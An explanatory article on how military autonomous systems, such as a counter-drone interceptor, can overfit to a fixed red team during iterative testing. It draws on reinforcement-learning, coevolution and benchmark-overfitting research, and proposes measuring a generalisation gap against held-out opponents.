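# Overfitting autonomous systems to a fixed red team in iterative testing

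## Red-blue test cycles and what overfitting to an opponent means

Armed forces test autonomous systems, which choose their own actions without moment-to-moment human control, against a mock enemy. By convention, the mock enemy is red and the system under test is blue. The red team may be people, scripts or software agents that have learned to attack. It attacks, the developers change the system in response, and the red team attacks again. If the red team stays essentially the same from round to round, the changes can produce a system that beats that team but remains weak against an enemy who fights differently, or even becomes weaker against that enemy than it was at the start. This is a form of what machine-learning researchers call overfitting, with the system fitted too closely to an opponent rather than to a set of data.

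### The test cycle

Imagine an interceptor drone built to find small attack drones and ram them before they reach a base. Once a month, its developers bring the current version to a test range. A red team of five pilots flies attack drones at a marked building, soldiers launch the interceptor, and government evaluators record the results: each attacker's path, speed and height, when the interceptor's camera locked on, whether it kept the lock, and whether the interceptor hit. In March, the pilots discover that a steep dive from high altitude gets them past the interceptor. The engineers retrain the recognition software on video of the dive and add a rule that tilts the camera upwards whenever the radar detects something at high altitude. Any such change, whether retraining, a new rule or a new setting, is a patch. In April, the same five pilots repeat the dive to see whether the patch works,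 then try any other attacks they can think of.

One test cycle consists of an attack, a patch and a retest. The programme also sets a threshold for moving the interceptor drone to the next stage, such as intercepting nine out of ten attacks for two months in a row.

The 2026 testing of the Bumblebee V2 followed much the same pattern. The Bumblebee is a quadcopter from the US firm Perennial Autonomy that locks onto other small drones and rams them. Its customer is Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, which works with soldiers and the maker to "constantly iterate" the design (Defense Daily, *Media Gaggle With Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley*). In April, 20 paratroopers tried the prototypes at Fort Bragg and gave feedback on the spot (Department of War, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, Paratroopers Test New Counter-UAS*, 2026). By July the quadcopter had undergone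 nine weeks of evaluation, and the last three weeks were its first formal assessment, with the 75th Ranger Regiment at Fort Benning (Roaten, *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor*, 2026).

According to Janes' *Special Report* (2026), Perennial Autonomy replaced a fixed camera with one on a pivoting mount, added sensors, and gave the drone automatic speed control for the last seconds before impact, which operators find hardest. An acquisition officer told the magazine that he had seen significant improvement between week one and week nine. The magazine's reporter also watched the interceptor lock onto a low-flying target and then lose it, and in a handful of other cases fly past the target before hitting it on a later pass. Roaten reports that at the end of the assessment the acquisition team was to recommend whether the Bumblebee should stay at this level of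 testing or move on to trials at several locations with different services.

Nobody in these accounts reports overfitting. But comparing week one with week nine measures progress against the target drones flown in those weeks, so it matters a lot who or what was flying them.

### Scripted, learning and human opponents

Evaluators at Fort Benning scripted the opponent by programming the flight paths of two types of target drone in advance, according to Roaten, in *Pentagon's C-UAS organization testing new red-air UAS*. One type came from the firm Dracoe, whose software automates targets for counter-drone training (Scher, 2026, *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense*). Scripts can contain plenty of variety. For an earlier demonstration at Yuma Proving Ground, the U.S. Army's *Joint counter UAS office plans future demos after strong first evaluation* describes up to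 16 scenarios that differed in direction, flight pattern, altitude, airspeed and type of threat. But until someone rewrites a script, the opponent behaves the same way in the same situation, and a developer who has seen all 16 scenarios has seen everything the opponent does. A task-force official told Roaten that more varied target vehicles give better test results. That is surely right, though a new airframe on an old flight path adds less than it seems to.

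A learning opponent changes its behaviour with experience, usually through reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward for how well it did, such as plus one for a hit and minus one for a miss. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Over thousands or millions of simulated engagements, training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. Developers can train either side this way. The agent that won the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 contest in simulated air combat, learned through reinforcement learning. Whichever side is learning, its opponent is part of the situation it learns from. If the opponent never makes a certain move, the agent never encounters that move in training and gets no reward for learning to counter it.

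*AI vs. AI* (Miles), a poster from the British engineering firm Frazer-Nash, describes red agents of this kind for attacks on computer networks. Each agent starts with a foothold on one device and no other information. It can search for neighbouring devices, inspect a device for vulnerabilities, or run an exploit to take it over. The designers set the reward to encourage different strategies, including the fastest route to a target and stealthy persistence. The trained agents found and took over their targets in networks of ten nodes.

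Such an opponent can be fixed in two senses. Developers may freeze it after training, which makes it a very complicated script. Or they may let it keep learning with the same reward and the same menu of actions. It will then get better at the attack it already favours, because an agent rewarded only for speed gets no reward for discovering stealth. The word "adaptive" in a sales brochure is little evidence that an opponent is not fixed in one of these senses. *Red Force as a Service Brings Realistic Counter-UAS Testing to Pendleton* (McNabb, 2026) describes a hired red force of drones whose supplier says that tests need threats that "learn, adapt, and coordinate". According to the same report, operators assign the drones' behaviours and the software carries them out across the fleet, which sounds closer to flexible scripting than to an enemy that learns.

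A human red team is fixed when its members, tools or permitted tactics stay essentially the same, however inventive the people are. The five pilots in the example may fly every sortie differently and still share a training course, two models of drone and a memory of what worked last month. They have one ground station, so they never attack from opposite sides at once. Range rules also limit tactics. McNabb notes that red-team events at the Pendleton range in Oregon exclude physical attack unless the organisers obtain specific approval. Test plans can further narrow the range of threats. Under US guidance in the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, programmes are expected to show performance against the threats identified in an intelligence agency's validated threat document.

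### Developmental and operational testing

Military testing has two broad purposes. Developmental testing looks for faults so that developers can repair them, and operational testing judges whether the system is effective and suitable when soldiers use it on their missions. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Tate and Sparrow (2018), analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit adviser to the US government, divide developmental testing further. Testers may want to characterise what the system does, diagnose why it misbehaves, or certify that it has reached an interim goal. Tate and Sparrow call it a common error to expect one test event to serve all these goals at once. They note that a physician orders different blood tests for a general check-up and for a particular set of symptoms.

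Autonomous systems need a lot of developmental testing. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear before it is built, but no comparable theory predicts how an autonomous system will behave from its algorithms and training data. Tate and Sparrow therefore expect development to rely on repeated experiments. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also recommends iterative testing, lists adversarial testing among its methods, and presents developmental testing as preparation for operational testing.

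A familiar red team is useful for finding and fixing faults. To learn whether April's patch stopped the dive flown in March, the engineers need a pilot who can repeat that dive in the same way. This familiarity becomes a problem when the same five pilots also decide whether the interceptor passes. By then the developers have spent months working on these pilots' attacks, with video of each one, so even if nobody cheats, a score of nine in ten partly measures how well the developers have studied these particular pilots.

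US policy already addresses this danger for data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, forbids using training data to evaluate operational performance. It also calls for an independent test set that shares no instances with the developers' data and that testers withhold from the developers. These rules concern datasets, however, and the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It expressly leaves out reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature.

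### Opponent overfitting and its two forms

Developers keep some data out of training and test the model on it because a model may overfit its training data. A model that learns to recognise drones from a thousand photographs may pick up anything that separates the photographs with drones from those without, including accidents such as a cloudy sky behind every drone. It would then score well on the training photographs and badly on new ones.

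Now put opponents in the place of photographs. *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling* (2021) sets the problem up in this way: *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling* (2021) gives the learning agent one set of opponent policies for training, Π_train, and another for testing, Π_test, with no policy in both:

Π_train ∩ Π_test = ∅

The agent must earn a high return against the second set after meeting only the first. In a test programme, the first set corresponds to the development opponents, whose attacks the developers see and patch against. The second corresponds to held-out opponents, whom the programme uses only for evaluation. Opponent overfitting is improvement against the development opponents that does not carry over to others.

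Overfitting to an opponent takes two forms, which invented figures for the interceptor can illustrate. Let S₀(r) be the share of attacks by opponent r that the first version stops, and S₁(r) the share it stops after a year of patching. Suppose the first version stops 40% of attacks from the house pilots and 40% from a team of strangers.

| Outcome after a year | House pilots: S₀ → S₁ | Strangers: S₀ → S₁ |
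|---|---|---|
| The gain carries over | 40% → 90% | 40% → 90% |
| No gain elsewhere | 40% → 90% | 40% → 40% |
| Lost ground elsewhere | 40% → 90% | 40% → 25% |

If the interceptor's results against the strangers did not change, it learned things from the patches that are true only of the house pilots, such as the look of their two drone models. If it did worse against the strangers, the patches weakened something it could do before. For example, the rule that tilts the camera up for high contacts may leave it slower to see a second drone that comes in low, which the house pilots never send. It is also possible for part of the gain to carry over to the strangers. The house pilots' score is the same in all three rows, so testing only against them cannot show which row applies.

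Experiments show that learning agents can overfit to an opponent, at least in games. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) used a family of mathematical attacker-defender games in which the best play is known. Defenders trained against an optimal attacker did well against it, but failed to generalise to a different attacker that is easier to beat in theory. They had learned to handle the optimal attacker's moves, but not worse moves that they had not seen. Testing against a strong red team may therefore not be enough to prepare a system for weaker opponents.

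A system overfitted to one attacker can do badly even against a similar one. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) reports that simulated fighters trained for very long became good against particular opponents but did not generalise to others, such as opponents trained with a different random seed, the arbitrary number used to initialise a training run.

This group of papers offers less evidence that adapting to one opponent makes a system worse against others. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020) studies attackers and defenders of a computer network that train by self-play, against current or earlier copies of the agents. It warns that an agent can adapt so closely to its current opponent that it becomes ineffective against other policies. *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020) adds that two policies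 trained together may fit each other's behaviour and then play badly against everyone else. Both papers present these points as background from earlier work, not as their own measurements. All four papers in the group also deal with software in simulation, where a training algorithm does the patching that engineers do on a test range.

### Why the problem is acute in defence

Fitting a system to its red team would be harmless if the enemy fought like the red team. Test programmes do try to make the two similar. Roaten writes that the evaluators at Fort Benning chose cheap target drones because the Bumblebee would most likely meet similar ones over sensitive US sites. Much of civilian machine learning can tolerate the equivalent assumption, since next month's photographs will resemble last month's and won't change in order to defeat the system. But an enemy can watch the interceptor at work,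 or capture one, and then choose his tactics.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, warns under the heading "the enemy gets a vote" that a system that reliably beat the humans in its tests could still be brittle, because a machine that decides systematically will lose to the right counter-strategy again and again. Its example is OpenAI Five, a team of software agents for the video game Dota 2. The agents began their first game against professionals well, but before it ended the players had worked out their policy and found a counter that consistently beat them. A retrained version defeated the world champions 2–0 the following year. OpenAI then opened it to the public for a few days, and some players eventually learned to beat it consistently, so the win over the champions had not shown that the policy was safe against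 people with time to study it.

A single gap of this sort may be enough for an attacker to damage a base. Major Modris Kairišs, who heads Latvia's Autonomous Systems Competence Center, said that interceptors have to succeed every time, while one attack drone that gets through can do the damage (Defense News, *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, 2026).

Repair after fielding is also slow. Miles expects defensive cyber agents to operate on equipment far from any data centre, where poor connections and safety and security rules limit retraining. He also expects military adversaries to have the resources and expertise for novel attacks, so the agents most likely to face such attacks are the hardest to update. Even with a good connection, a patch needs checking. The 2017 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Tate and Sparrow quote, required any change made after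 initial operational testing to be verified and tested again, including a regression test to check that the change had not damaged critical safety features. Attackers have no such obligation, and Porter and colleagues argue that software built to fool a system's neural networks can adapt faster than the system because it has no core functions to protect. For battlefield tactics, they recommend that testers compare how long an adversary needs to find the system's policy and a counter to it with how long the developers need to respond.

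## How repeated patching fits a system to one opponent

A year of patching may make it easier for an enemy to find a counter to the interceptor. A payoff matrix, a table used in game theory to record how each choice by one side fares against each choice by the other, shows how this can happen.

### The payoff matrix

In a payoff matrix for a test programme, each row is a version of the system, each column is a red tactic, and each entry is the share of engagements that version wins against that tactic. In the invented example below, the red team uses only tactic A, and the developers patch the system three times.

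| | A | B | C | D | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Version 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Version 2 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Version 3 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The system's score against the red team rises 40 points, from 0.55 to 0.95. Its average over the four tactics rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, because it loses a total of 35 points against B, C and D. Its worst score falls from 0.45 to 0.30. The developers see only column A, where each version scores higher than the last.

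Most red teams use more than one tactic, but a fixed mix of tactics has the same effect. Let M(i, j) be the win rate of version i against tactic j, and let q(j) be the share of sorties on which the red team uses tactic j. The score of version i is then

s(i) = q(A)·M(i, A) + q(B)·M(i, B) + q(C)·M(i, C) + q(D)·M(i, D)

Developers who keep only the patches that raise s move towards the version with the highest possible s. That version is the best response to the red team, meaning the policy that does best against that one unchanging opponent. If the team never uses D, then q(D) is zero, and column D can fall to zero without changing s. A tactic that the team uses on 5% of sorties affects s only slightly. Losing 20 points against it lowers s by one point, which a gain of just over one point on all the other sorties would offset.

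Some patches, such as a faster motor, might raise all four columns. But many use something that the system needs elsewhere. For example, a camera pointed up cannot also watch the ground, and a neural network uses the same internal settings to recognise every kind of attack. If a patch does harm in column D, the developers will see no test result that would lead them to undo it.

Version 3 may still be the better system to field, depending on how often the enemy uses A. Suppose he uses A on a share p of his attacks and D on the rest. Version 0 then wins 0.45 + 0.10p of the engagements and version 3 wins 0.30 + 0.65p, so version 3 is better whenever p is above about 0.27. The patches would be worthwhile against an enemy who dives on every third attack. But the enemy chooses p, and once he discovers D he has no reason to keep using A. He then gets through 70% of the time, compared with 5% for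 the red team. The gap between the red team's success rate and that of an opponent optimised against the frozen system is one measure of exploitability.

### Retraining, hand-written rules and selection

Test programmes can arrive at version 3 by retraining the system, by writing rules for it, or simply by choosing between versions.

Retraining starts with recordings or simulations of the month's engagements. A training algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings so that it would have done better in those engagements. The algorithm uses whatever helps, including incidental details such as the look of the house pilots' drones. The adjusted settings also determine how the system behaves in situations the red team never creates.

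The defenders in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, who failed against an easier attacker than the one they had trained against, are an unusually clear example, because the perfect defence in their game is a simple rule. The attacker has pieces on a board with K levels and wins if one of them reaches the top. On each turn he divides his pieces into two groups. The defender destroys one group, and the pieces in the other move up a level. A piece at level l has the value

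2^−(K − l)

which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chose groups by tossing a coin. When the values of all the pieces add up to less than 1, a defender who always destroys the more valuable group is certain to win, whatever the attacker does.

The researchers began games with a total value of 0.95, which the defender can always win but with little room for mistakes. The optimal attacker makes the two groups as equal as possible. The easier attacker puts only 10 to 40% of the value in the smaller group, so the more valuable group should be easy to pick. The researchers investigated the failure and found that trained defenders sometimes destroyed an empty group instead of one with a piece in it, so they had not learned the rule of destroying the more valuable group. Other defenders, trained against an attacker that was itself learning, did noticeably better against the easier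 attacker, although they had not trained against it either.

Engineers who write rules by hand can make a similar mistake. Suppose they see on video that the house pilots pause for a second at high altitude before diving, so they write a rule: if the radar shows a high contact that has stopped moving, tilt the camera up. The rule works against these pilots, but the pause is only their habit, so the rule does nothing against a stranger who dives without pausing. An enemy who learns of the rule can exploit it by sending a cheap drone to hover at altitude while another comes in low. After a year there may be thirty such rules, each checked against the sorties that prompted it, and two may require opposite camera movements at the same moment. Rules are safer than retraining in one respect, because an engineer can read a rule and ask whether its trigger is something every attacker must do or just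 a habit of the house pilots.

Selection can overfit a system even if nobody trains or adjusts it against the red team. If four firms had built the four versions in the table without ever seeing the red team fly, a programme that picked the highest score against A would still buy version 3, which has the worst result against D. The same happens on a smaller scale whenever developers try several settings and keep the one that did best last month. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes procurement wargames as the most constrained type. Organisers repeat tightly controlled scenarios many times to measure the differences between a few pieces of equipment. The repetition makes the comparison fair, but it shows only which equipment suits those scenarios.

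Luck also inflates the best version's score. If ten versions each have a true win rate of 50% and fly 20 sorties apiece, the best of them will typically win 13 or 14, or about 67%. Flying that version again against the same red team would expose the luck, but repeat flights would not expose opponent overfitting, because version 3 really does win 95% of its engagements against A.

### How the red team stops exploring

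A red team that searched for the tactic the interceptor stops least often could prevent much of this. In the example, D would have worked more often than A, even against version 0. But pilots know the results only of the tactics they have flown. Version 0 stops D 45% of the time, so a team that abandons any tactic that fails on the first attempt may never learn that D works better.

Reusing old attacks is often sensible, and not only for retests, because the pilots have practised them and the scripts already exist. A red team that learns by reinforcement also tends to repeat attacks, because each success leaves fewer tries for anything else. Repetition becomes a problem when it fills the schedule. By version 3 the dive works on one sortie in twenty, and the developers learn almost nothing from a day of dives except that the old patch still holds.

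Computer scientists have seen this problem in competitive coevolution. In this method, a program keeps a population of candidate attackers and a population of candidate defenders, scores each candidate by its contests with the other side, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites 1998 work by Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack on one way the process stalls, in which the two sides settle into a stable equilibrium and neither produces anything new. A red team that always flies the dive and a development team that always refines its response to it would be in much the same position.

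Making the red team stronger does not always help. In their review of the field, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, describe disengagement, in which one side gets so far ahead that it wins every contest. All the losers then have the same score, so the program cannot tell which of them is nearest to winning. Some designers have responded by changing what they reward. Under a method called reduced virulence, an attacker that wins a share x of its contests earns

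f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v²

where v is a setting between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, more wins always bring more reward. At v = 0.5, the reward is highest for an attacker that wins exactly half its contests. A range commander could borrow the idea by asking the red team for attacks that sometimes work, since an attack that always fails, or always succeeds, cannot separate one version of the interceptor from the next.

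### Cycles and forgetting

In some contests, a player who beats a strong opponent can still lose to someone that opponent beats. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Tactics that form a loop like this are called non-transitive, or intransitive. If rock also beat paper, the tactics would be transitive and could be ranked from best to worst.

When the interceptor's camera is level, a steep dive gets through, and tilting the camera up stops the dive but lets a low approach through. Engineers who always patch against the most recent successful attack could alternate between the two positions for years, and every patch would pass its retest. If a fixed red team only dived, they would tilt the camera up once and stop. The score would stay high from then on, and the results would not show that a low approach could now get through.

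*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) uses three simple number games to study such loops. It describes a population that "chases its own tail", returning to strategies it has already tried although each step looks like an improvement. It also distinguishes a player's perceived performance, measured against current opponents, from its performance on an outside standard. In a test programme, the red-team score is the perceived performance. *Complex competitive systems and competitive thermodynamics* (2013) presents a more general theory of competition and describes the same weakness in dominant competitors. Where competition is intransitive, they tend to adapt to their current rivals and may become unstable against challenges they don't currently face.

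A system can also lose an ability without any loop between tactics. Machine-learning researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on a new task damages performance on an old one. In the board game with groups of pieces, the researchers trained defenders first on a short board and then on a taller one. The earlier practice helped in easy games, but in harder games, where the defender had less room for error, the two rounds of training interfered badly with each other.

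Random drift alone can make a system lose an ability that nothing tests. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge ran a game between two populations of 25 strings, each string made of 100 ones and zeros, where the string with more ones wins. When random changes were equally likely to produce a one or a zero in both populations, competition drove both to the maximum of 100 ones. Without competition, the same changes would be expected to take them to about 50. Patches are not random, but a patch made for another purpose can damage an untested ability in the same way.

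Lehigh University describes an example from an experiment in which yeast evolved for 1,000 generations. The original yeast carried a virus that made a toxin, and was immune to that toxin. As the yeast evolved, it stopped producing the toxin and later lost the immunity. Because its descendants no longer encountered the toxin, losing the immunity did them no harm until the researchers put them back with an ancestor that still made it.

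### When a game's structure makes overfitting severe or mild

The damage a fixed red team does depends partly on how many of these loops the contest contains. If tactics differed only in difficulty, so that any version of the system that stopped the hardest attack would also stop the others, a single strong red team would be enough. At the other extreme, every improvement against one tactic would make the system weaker against another.

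Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy lie between these extremes and share a shape. In this picture, all the possible strategies for a game form a spinning top standing on its point. Height is general strength, and a strategy high up usually beats one low down. Width is the variety of strategies at the same level, which beat one another in loops. The top is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everybody. It is widest in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrows again near the best possible play.

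To test the idea, the researchers took games including Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, and generated about 1,000 computer players for most of them. The players had different amounts of look-ahead, and some tried to lose. The researchers recorded how each player did against every other, then sorted the players into layers. The top layer contained the strategies in a Nash equilibrium, a mix against which no opponent can gain an advantage. The researchers removed those strategies, found the equilibrium of the remaining ones to get the next layer, and repeated this until none were left. A layer with many members means that players at that level need many styles to cover one another's weaknesses. The real games all showed the predicted shape.

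The most useful experiment for test programmes varied the number of opponents. It started with a group of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a player that beat the group on average. When several players qualified, the weakest was chosen, to imitate a learning algorithm that improves no more than it has to. Small groups kept cycling through strategies, but once the group passed a certain size, which varied between games, the process reached the strongest strategy in almost every case. Of two artificial games also tested, the purely transitive Elo game needed only one opponent, while no number of opponents stopped the cycling in the Disc game, where strategies beat each other in loops.

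If military contests have a similar shape, opponent overfitting should be worst for a system of middling strength that faces many styles of attack but trains against only one or two. It should be mild where a single quality, such as speed or sensor range, decides most engagements. A red team that covers the main styles at the system's own level would then be more useful than a very strong team with one style.

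Some of this carries over to human play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of human games, with the most looping among players rated roughly 1300 to 1700 Elo, well below master level. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

It is much less certain that these findings apply to combat. Czarnecki and colleagues study games that people chose to play because they are interesting, and in which both sides have the same options or take turns in each role. An attack drone and an interceptor have different jobs, and an enemy can invent a tactic that adds a new column to the matrix. Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains loops of at least 2^1000 strategies, by imagining players who use their early moves to signal who they are and then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged chart. The proof shows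 how much room there is for loops, but they acknowledge that people are unlikely to play such strategies. The narrow tip also doesn't guarantee that a very strong system is safe, since Go programs far above human level have lost to attackers that amateurs can beat.

An orderly set of results can be misleading too. Cebra and Strang (2022), in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, argue that most real competitive systems are mainly transitive because competitors that resemble one another tend to form a hierarchy, even where the contest leaves plenty of room for loops. This is reassuring if future enemies will fight much like the red team. But tests against five pilots from the same training course might produce a neat ranking of the interceptor's versions that would not hold against pilots from elsewhere.

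### Earlier discoveries of the problem

Software testers have long known a version of this problem, which Boris Beizer called the pesticide paradox in the 1990 edition of *Software Testing Techniques*. He observed that every method of finding or preventing bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that it cannot catch. Repeating the method therefore does less and less, as with insects that survive a spray. A test suite that once found a dozen faults a week eventually finds none, because the programmers have fixed everything it can find. The paradox matches the milder form of opponent overfitting, in which gains against one opponent don't carry over. It doesn't by itself explain how a system becomes weaker against other opponents.

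Early researchers in coevolution hoped that learning opponents would solve the problem. In 1990 Danny Hillis was evolving sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put lists of numbers in order. He also evolved the test lists, rewarding those that the networks failed to sort, and got significantly better networks than with random lists. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, a paper on evolving players for a simulated chase, argued that there was "no danger of overfitting a static expert" because every contest between evolving players is different.

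An opponent that changes also causes problems. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge list overspecialisation alongside cycling and disengagement. In overspecialisation, a population improves at only part of the game and produces brittle solutions that do not generalise. They report that overspecialisation is more likely when a problem has several objectives, cycling when it contains intransitive loops, and disengagement when one side has the easier job. A base-defence contest could easily have all three features. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* gives the example of a chess player whose opponents develop alongside it, where change in the opponents does not guarantee overall progress. Ficici showed that even the best solution a conventional coevolutionary algorithm has reported so far need not improve steadily over time.

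In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a remedy called the hall of fame. The program saves the best member of each generation and tests later candidates against these old champions as well as current opponents, so candidates that forget an old skill score lower. However, the archive grows with every generation and becomes slow to use. Preserving old opponents also did not solve the problem in general. According to *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), earlier experiments had still shown no evidence of long-term global progress. A later method by Simione and Nolfi periodically splits off separate populations and brings back the individuals that do well across several of them. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge report that this method has encouraged continual progress in robots that chase and evade one another.

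*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) notes that loops can also help by preserving variety and keeping a population from settling too early on one strategy.

In 2017 researchers ran into the same difficulties with neural networks. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* trained simulated wrestlers, some humanoid and some four-legged (called ants), to knock each other down or out of a ring. Besides the failure against unfamiliar opponents, the researchers saw win rates swing during long training runs as each wrestler adapted to its opponent's latest changes. They then compared wrestlers that differed only in which earlier versions of their opponent they had practised against. The table gives each one's average win rate against the other three of its body type, with draws and losses making up the rest.

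| Practice opponents | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half of versions | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Practising only against the latest version gave the fewest wins for both bodies, although for ants the difference from the next two rows is tiny. For humanoids, adding the whole history helped much less than adding half of it, and humanoids trained on the whole history lost about as often as those trained only against the latest version. The researchers suggest that the earliest humanoids could not stand up, so their opponents learned nothing from them, whereas even an ant that moves at random is a reasonable opponent in a small ring.

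They also trained three wrestlers together, drawing each one's opponents at random from the current and past versions of all three. They then matched the best of these against the best of three trained separately. The humanoid from the shared pool won clearly more often, but the ant did about as well as its rival. The researchers suspect that ants from different training runs behave too much alike for the extra opponents to help.

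## Why the red-team score misleads and how to measure the gap

If the interceptor stops 73% of attacks in its tests, an enemy may still get through much more than 27% of the time. The error can come from both luck and the choice of test opponent, and extra test flights reduce only the error from luck.

### Selection error and opponent error

Selection error is the effect of luck on the best version's score, as in the earlier example of ten equally good versions. Suppose developers try 20 versions of the interceptor and fly 50 engagements with each, and every version really stops 60% of the red team's attacks. Chance spreads the 20 scores around 60%, with a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of

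√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07

On average, the highest of 20 such scores lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The developers should therefore expect their highest-scoring version to reach about 73%, even though it is no better than the other 19.

Opponent error arises when the red team does not represent the opponents that the system will meet. Let Ŝ(R) be the share of the red team's attacks that the chosen version stopped in tests, S(R) the share it would stop in the long run, and S(E) the share of the enemy's attacks it would stop. Then

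Ŝ(R) − S(E) = [Ŝ(R) − S(R)] + [S(R) − S(E)]

The first bracket is selection error and the second is opponent error. If all 20 versions would stop only 45% of the enemy's attacks, more testing has this effect:

| Engagements per version | Expected best score | Selection error | Opponent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73% | 13 points | 15 points |
| 500 | 64% | 4 points | 15 points |
| 5,000 | 61% | 1 point | 15 points |

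Running 5,000 engagements per version gives a precise estimate of how well the interceptor does against the red team, which is not the opponent it is meant to defeat. The narrow margin of error may even make the score look more trustworthy than it did after 50 engagements.

Machine-learning competitions provide real cases of selection error. On Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, entrants submit predictions as often as the rules allow and see a public score based on part of the test data. The final ranking uses the rest. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data with almost 2,000 participants. The team at the top of the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, report many complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated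 public scores.

### Reassuring evidence from fixed test sets

Selection error on fixed test sets has been smaller than many researchers feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image-recognition models for almost ten years. They used the same image sources and labelling instructions as the originals, then ran a decade's worth of models on the new sets. Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

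Such a drop can have three causes. Researchers may have tuned their models to the old test photographs, the new photographs may be different in kind, or the new sample may be harder by chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet photographs, chance could account for only about one percentage point of the drop. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. If tuning to the old photographs had caused the drop, the later models, which had been tuned more, should have improved little on the new ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest new images.

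*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. The two scores agreed closely in nearly all of them, even though some had drawn as many as 35,000 submissions. Where the best entries did show overfitting, it typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Five of the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy were exceptions, with large gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. Three others had a public or final test set of about 100 to 200 examples. The last had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a reasoning-puzzle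 competition, also acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores against the same 100 hidden tasks.

This suggests that a developer who compares many versions over thousands of simulated engagements probably need not worry much about selection error, or picking a version that was just lucky. It is much less reassuring about opponent error. Kaggle entrants receive one number for each submission and never see the answers, whereas the interceptor's engineers have video of every dive and patch the system to stop it. That is closer to training directly on the test set, which Recht and colleagues call the extreme case of tuning to it.

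The new photographs also came from the same sources as the old ones, and even that small change lowered the best ImageNet model's score by 11 points. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that changes in the data are a more pressing problem than repeated use of a test set. A new enemy is a far bigger change than a new set of photographs, and a deliberate one. The image models kept their ranking because nobody chose the new photographs to defeat the leading model. An enemy would choose tactics to defeat the leading system, such as tactic D against version 3 of the interceptor.

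### The generalisation gap

The most direct way to look for opponent error is to test the same version against held-out opponents. The generalisation gap is

G = S(development opponents) − S(held-out opponents)

If the interceptor stops 90% of the house pilots' attacks and 40% of the strangers', the gap is 50 points.

A gap does not prove overfitting, because the strangers may simply be better pilots. Suppose the first version stopped 40% of the house pilots' attacks and 25% of the strangers', and after a year of patching the figures are 90% and 75%. The gap is 15 points both times, and the whole gain carried over. Testers should therefore fly the first version against the strangers as well and look at how the gap changes:

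ΔG = G(after patching) − G(before patching)

This is the same idea as comparing old and new image models. It requires the programme to keep a working copy of the first version, which is easy for software but harder when the camera mount and sensors have also changed.

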